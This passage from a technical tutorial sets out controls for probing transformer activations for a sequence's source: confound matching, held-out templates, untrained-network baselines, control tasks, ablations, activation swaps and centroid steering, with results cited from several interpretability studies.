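Format is the easiest to match. The experimenter gives both sources the same prompts, strips headings, list markers, extra spaces and end-of-text markers from their outputs, and runs the cleaned text through the model.

Probing the last token of every sequence lets a probe use position as a proxy for length, so it is safer to probe the same position in every sequence, such as the hundredth token. Length can still matter there, because a short essay is closer to its conclusion by that point. Sorting the sequences into length bins and keeping equal numbers from each source in each bin corrects for this.

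Suppose source A wrote 700 short sequences and 300 long ones, and source B wrote 300 short and 700 long. Length alone then identifies the source 70% of the time. Keeping 300 sequences from each source in each length bin leaves 1,200 sequences and reduces that to 50%. It also changes the accuracy ceiling. Only three sevenths of A's short sequences and of B's long ones remain, so the ideal observer has to multiply the odds on A by 3/7 for a short sequence and by 7/3 for a long one.

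Vocabulary has too many dimensions to match across sources with simple bins. The experimenter can instead train a classifier on word counts alone, group the sequences into ranges by the probability it gives to source A, and keep equal numbers from each source in each range. A new word-count classifier should then score close to chance on the matched data, and if it doesn't, the ranges were too wide.

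Matching too much can remove the differences that identify the source. For the two coins, matching sequences of the same length on their number of heads would remove all evidence of which coin produced them, and even a perfect probe would fall to 50% accuracy. The experimenter should decide beforehand which differences count as the source.

Both probes need refitting on the matched data because matching can change the gap between their accuracies. If activations from the same source were close together mainly because of vocabulary, the k-NN probe will lose more accuracy than the linear one.

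### Testing on unseen templates

Matching only removes cues that the experimenter thought of, but testing on new templates can catch others. The experimenter writes perhaps ten templates, uses each one with both sources, and keeps each one within a single fold, so the probes are always tested on templates they weren't trained on.

A stricter test deliberately confounds source with template in the training data. Source A appears only with template 1 and source B only with template 2, and the test set swaps the pairing. A probe that learned the source keeps its accuracy, while the accuracy of a probe that learned the template falls towards 0%.

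A new template can harm the two probes differently. Suppose it adds the same vector $u$ to every activation. The linear probe's scores shift by the same amount for every sequence, so adjusting the biases repairs the damage. The k-NN probe compares the shifted activation $x+u$ with each training activation $x'$:

$$\|x+u-x'\|^2 = \|x-x'\|^2 + 2u\cdot x - 2u\cdot x' + \|u\|^2.$$

The term $-2u\cdot x'$ favours training activations that lie far along $u$, whatever their source. Subtracting each template's average activation removes this shift for both probes. This needs no source labels, but every template must have the same mix of sources.

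Reporting AUC as well as accuracy helps show what went wrong, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* gives an example with a regression probe for bracket nesting depth. Its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth on familiar data. When the probe was trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested on sequences of at least 128, the correlation fell to 0.18 and the $R^2$ to −2.20. The predictions still tended to rise with depth, but they were on the wrong scale. A probe for the most recent unclosed bracket stayed at 100% on the same test.

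### Did training create the structure?

The main control for this question is an untrained network. The experimenter takes the same architecture with random weights, runs the same sequences through it, and fits and tunes both probes again on the same folds. Several random initialisations are better than one. Probes on an untrained network can score quite well, as they did on Ray and colleagues' mixture of two Mess3 processes.

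Even an untrained network is guaranteed to do well when few prefixes are possible. In $d$ dimensions, a linear readout can fit any labels or values assigned to up to $d+1$ points in general position. If a position has at most $d+1$ possible prefixes, and their activations are in general position, the readout can therefore reproduce any function of the prefix. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* points out that this happens in its artificial language, which has 32 possible prefixes at the first position and 256 at the second, while the activations have 768 dimensions. Even a random layer therefore makes every function of the prefix linearly readable at those two positions. Later positions have too many prefixes for this guarantee. With 768 dimensions, it holds for up to nine coin tosses, which have 512 possible outcomes, and for up to six tokens of Mess3, which has a three-token vocabulary.

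The same paper shows that a variable can be easy to read even when it explains little of the variance in the activations. It models each activation as a sum of vectors, one for each hidden variable in the sentence, and calculates how much of the variance each vector explains. In the third layer of a trained network, a linear probe could read one hidden variable almost perfectly even though its vector explained less than about 10% of the variance. A k-NN probe could easily miss such a variable.

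### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) compared trained models with several controls. The data came from hidden Markov models with four states and six tokens. The transition probabilities were the same in every setting, but in the "easy" setting each state mostly produced its own tokens, while in the "hard" setting all four produced nearly the same mix. Abdullah X trained five small transformers for each of three settings and fitted linear maps from their activations to the ideal observer's beliefs about the current state.

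The table gives the $R^2$ for the trained models, then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and recovered beliefs, which is zero for a perfect match.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$, trained model | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| KL, trained model | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.00294 |
| KL, untrained model | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.00293 |
| KL, last four tokens only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.00040 |

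The trained models did not reliably outperform untrained ones, and a linear map from the last four tokens did as well or better in every setting. An $R^2$ of 0.925 is therefore not good evidence here that the model had learned to track the state.

The hard setting is less informative than it looks, because a model could have met the training target while ignoring the context. Training stopped once a model's loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal predictor's. The published probabilities imply that even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve on fixed token frequencies by only about 0.019 nats, so it isn't surprising that training made no difference.

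A four-token baseline is also unusually strong here, because the states change every few tokens and older evidence soon goes out of date. When the source stays fixed, evidence keeps accumulating, so the baseline should use the whole history, summarized as counts of heads and tails for coins and transition counts for Markov chains.

### Running every control on both probes

X also grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means and matched each cluster to a hidden state. In the easy and medium settings, the clusters identified the state 49.1% and 43.2% of the time. A linear probe scored 55.1% and 51.2%, within a point of the ceilings of 55.7% and 51.7%. (In the hard setting the ceiling was only 38.0%, and always naming the commonest state would score about 37%.)

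X also used the clusters to estimate how often one state follows another. In the medium setting, the estimate's KL divergence from the true transition probabilities was 0.221 for trained models and 0.271 for untrained ones. The linear map had found no difference between these two groups. So training seems to have changed the distances between activations without making the beliefs any easier to read linearly. The evidence comes from five models per setting and a comparison that X added after the main experiment, but it shows why each probe needs its own control.

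The contrast is even larger for the four-token baseline, which was the best of the three under a linear map. With clustering, its transition estimates were worse than those from random labels in every setting, with divergences of 0.78 to 1.03 compared with 0.36 for random labels.

This is partly because a k-NN probe on raw tokens, unlike a linear probe, gives every position equal weight. If each of the last $h$ tokens is coded as a one-hot vector, the squared distance between two histories is twice the number of positions where they differ, so the nearest neighbours are the histories with the most matching tokens.

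These invented figures show how a control can change the interpretation of a gap:

| | Linear | k-NN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| Untrained model | 85% | 62% | −23 points |

Compared with the untrained model, training raised the k-NN probe's accuracy by 22 points and the linear probe's by only 5, so training increased the source's influence on distances more than the gap of −6 points alone might suggest.

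### Other baselines and what they rule out

A baseline that uses the raw input can be too weak. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and this is also the answer. The models got 99.83% of held-out questions right. At the token for $D$, a linear probe recovered the rounded quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, whereas a regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.50. This doesn't show that the models learned to compute the quotient, because it was already fairly easy to decode from the untrained networks. At that token, training never closed more than about a third of the gap between the untrained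 networks' $R^2$ and a perfect 1. The untrained network is a stronger control than the regression because even random layers combine their inputs non-linearly.

A shuffled-label control can expose leakage, but it rules out much less than a comparison with an untrained network. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the text, so a probe that relies on format, or one trained on an untrained network's activations, will easily beat this control. In X's easy setting, transition estimates from randomly shuffled states had a divergence of 0.379, compared with 0.114 for the trained models and 0.120 for the untrained ones.

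Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), measure how well a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by learning which word has which label. Its selectivity is

$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

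A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity might have memorised the real labels too. (What this says about the representation is part of the dispute over how powerful a probe should be.)

To adapt the method to sources, we have to attach the random labels to something that recurs across sequences. If each sequence had its own random label, a probe could only guess the label of a new sequence. One option is to assign each token in the vocabulary a random source label and train both probes to predict the current token's label. If the k-NN probe does very well on this task, neighbouring activations mostly share their current token, which could explain a negative gap on the real task. The linear probe can also do well if the vocabulary is small compared with the number of dimensions, so selectivity should be calculated separately for each probe.

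### The source or the next-token forecast?

Even if training did create the structure, the probe may be reading the model's next-token forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tests this for hidden-state beliefs in six open language models. It measures how well a linear map can recover the beliefs from the true next-token probabilities and, separately, from their logarithms. If a linear map recovers the beliefs better from the activations than from either of these, the activations must contain something more than the forecast in either form.

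They did better in two of the four families of hidden Markov models. In a third, they beat the logarithms, but for most of the language models they beat the probabilities themselves in only about half of the cases. In the Mess3 family, beliefs and forecasts are linearly equivalent, so the comparison can't distinguish them. As the theory predicts, the advantage over the forecast was generally larger for processes where the forecast determined the beliefs less fully.

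The same study also checks whether the probe depends only on very recent tokens. It gives the language models simpler sequences that match the real process in token frequencies, or in the frequencies of adjacent pairs, but without longer-range structure. For most processes, beliefs based on a longer stretch of tokens were easier to decode from the real sequences than from the simpler ones. Scores on the simpler sequences were still surprisingly high in three of the four families.

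An experimenter can fit both probes to the ideal forecast as well as to the activations, and compare the results. A stricter test uses only contexts where both sources have the same next-token probabilities. For example, two sources might differ in what follows "a" and "b" but not in what follows "c". Just after a "c", the ideal forecast contains no information about the source, so any accuracy above chance must come from something else in the activation.

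In ordinary language models, it's important to use the true forecast for this comparison, not the model's own output scores. Those scores are a linear function of the normalised final activation, and they usually far outnumber its dimensions, so they would normally determine it completely. A linear probe on the scores would then do as well as one on the normalised activation, whatever the activation contains.

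### Does the model use it?

To find out whether the source affects the model's predictions, the experimenter has to change the activation and see how the output changes. With synthetic sources, the experimenter can use the ideal observer to calculate the expected change. If coin A lands heads with probability 0.6 and coin B with probability 0.4, changing a confident belief in coin A to a confident belief in coin B should lower the forecast for heads from about 0.6 to about 0.4. If the forecast drops to 0.1, the change has probably disrupted something else.

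One approach is to remove the direction that the linear probe found. If $v$ is that direction with length one and $m$ is the average activation, the new activation is

$$x' = x - \big((x-m)\cdot v\big)\,v,$$

which sets the component along $v$ to its average. With $K$ sources there are up to $K-1$ directions to remove. The experimenter should then fit a new probe, because the source may still be readable from another direction.

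The bracket study used a version of this on two-layer transformers that had to match every closing bracket to the most recent unclosed one. In its harder tasks, removing the directions for nesting depth didn't reduce accuracy. Another probe had found directions for how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. In the basic task, removing two of these didn't reduce accuracy either, while removing two random directions reduced it by 20 points on average. But in the harder tasks, blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random token.

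*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* also reports two results that weaken the evidence that the model ignored depth and distance. In the first, the study removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, and attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes were fitted to the output of the final layer, when attention had already found the bracket, so removing the information from that output may have been too late to affect the search.

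In the second result, a linear probe on the residual stream perfectly identified the type of bracket to be closed. The model has to know this type to give the right answer, yet removing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention. Removing a direction can therefore make the model seem not to use information that it needs.

A model may also have several routes to the same answer. In a test where models had to match the verb in a sentence to its subject, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models. The fourth could still get the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when both routes were blocked.

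### Swapping activations between sources

Another approach replaces an activation from one sequence with the activation at the same layer and position in a second, donor sequence. If the model uses the source, a donor from a different source should change the forecast more than a donor from the same source. Unlike removal, this puts a real activation into the network, so it works even if the model doesn't represent the source along a separate direction. Gibson and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped activations between Markov chains.

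X swapped activations from the same cluster and from different clusters, and measured the KL divergence between the forecasts before and after:

| | Same cluster | Different cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 | 0.2269 |
| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 | 0.0722 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |

The effect was clear in the easy and medium settings and tiny in the hard one, but a swap replaces everything in the activation. In the easy setting, three of the four states produce their most likely token more than 70% of the time, so activations in different clusters will often come from positions with different current tokens. Some of the effect may come from the current token alone. A test for a source should use donors that match the original sequence in position, current token and, if possible, hidden state.

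Darade and Thorat used carefully chosen donor questions to test what the output positions read from the token for $D$. They left the activation at that token unchanged and replaced only what the output positions read from it through attention. Each donor question differed from the original in just one of the three inputs, $N$, $B$ or $D$. If the outputs were reading the quotient, changing any of the inputs should have affected the answer. When $N$ or $B$ differed, the models gave the original answer every time. When $D$ differed, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

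So the outputs depended on that token only for the digit position, even though a linear probe could find the whole quotient in it. The models may still compute the quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyse in detail. An equivalent source experiment would use some donors that differ only in source and others that differ only in hidden state.

A swap at one position can also miss a source that the model uses, because later layers can attend to earlier tokens and recompute it. Something similar happened in the in-context study, which moved the models' beliefs towards different values over the last 5,000 tokens. Changes made after about the first third of the layers usually carried through to the forecast information in later layers, but the network often undid changes made in earlier layers and restored the original forecast. A source test should therefore cover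 several layers and, if possible, many positions.

A variant for the k-NN probe is to replace an activation with its nearest neighbour from the other source, and compare the effect with that of using a neighbour from the same source at about the same distance. This keeps the rest of the activation as similar as possible and tests the probe's measure of closeness.

### Moving an activation to another source's centroid

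The experimenter can also replace an activation with another source's centroid, or shift it by the difference between the two sources' centroids, much as in language steering. Shifting preserves how the activation differs from its own source's centroid, which replacement discards.

X replaced the activation at one position with a centroid and measured the divergence between the model's forecast and the target state's token probabilities. In the easy setting, the divergence was 0.785 without a replacement, 0.323 with the right centroid and 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard setting, the corresponding figures were 0.0393, 0.0223 and 0.0228, so either centroid improved the match by about the same amount. Without the wrong centroid as a control, the improvement in the hard setting would have looked like evidence that the model used the state.

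Centroids are least useful where the k-NN probe has the advantage. In the byline example, both authors have their centroid at the origin, so the shift is zero. If one source's activations form a disc and the other's form a ring around it, the ring's centroid is in the middle of the disc, where all the nearby activations belong to the disc's source. In such cases, a failed centroid test isn't evidence for or against the model using the source.

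Any large enough change to the activations can affect the output, so the experimenter also needs to try other changes of the same size. Sahoo and colleagues steered their model from one kind of reasoning towards another on questions it had answered wrongly. It then got 40.0% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. If $r$ of $n$ random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, which here was $6/21 = 0.286$. But they used at most 15 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. With only 20 random directions, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.048. Random directions may also be too easy to beat, since most of them have little to do with how activations normally vary. Differences between the centroids of two topics would be a tougher comparison.

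Changing the source usually changes the next-token forecast too, so the model may respond to the new forecast without using the source for anything else. Because of this problem, the in-context study also shifted beliefs in ways that kept the next-token probabilities the same. The new belief was readable in later layers, but the study could not establish whether it influenced predictions for later tokens. With synthetic sources, the experimenter can make the change just after a "c", when both sources predict the same next token, and check whether the forecasts differ once an "a" or a "b" appears.

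### When a causal test is too easy to pass

Some causal tests use a trained map to split an activation into separate variables. The experimenter swaps one variable between two sequences, inverts the map to turn the result back into an activation, and lets the network continue. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues argue that such a test means little if the map can be arbitrarily non-linear. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any network and any algorithm there is a map that makes the network appear to follow the algorithm. In one experiment, randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task got perfect results on the causal test.

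Suppose $\varphi$ maps each activation to a source $s$ and a remainder $r$. The test changes $s$ from A to B, keeps $r$, and gives the network the activation $\varphi^{-1}(B, r)$. Nothing limits which activations may share a remainder, so the map can pair each activation labelled A with one labelled B that happens to produce the desired output. Changing $s$ then replaces the whole activation with its partner, and the test succeeds even if the network doesn't represent the source separately.

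One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, so that the source must correspond to a fixed set of directions. This prevents arbitrary pairing but assumes that the network represents the source linearly. A model that stored the source as in the byline example would fail the test even if it used the source in every prediction.

Another reply is that a correct account of the network should also hold on new data. A map that has only memorised pairs of activations should fail on new sequences, templates and lengths. The experimenter can also train the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it does equally well there, its success probably comes from the map itself rather than from anything the network learned. These checks make a false success less likely, but a powerful enough map could still learn a pairing rule that works on new sequences.

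Direct swaps between real activations avoid the problem because they don't need a trained map. But they can't show which part of the activation caused the effect, so the experimenter has to rely on well-matched donors.
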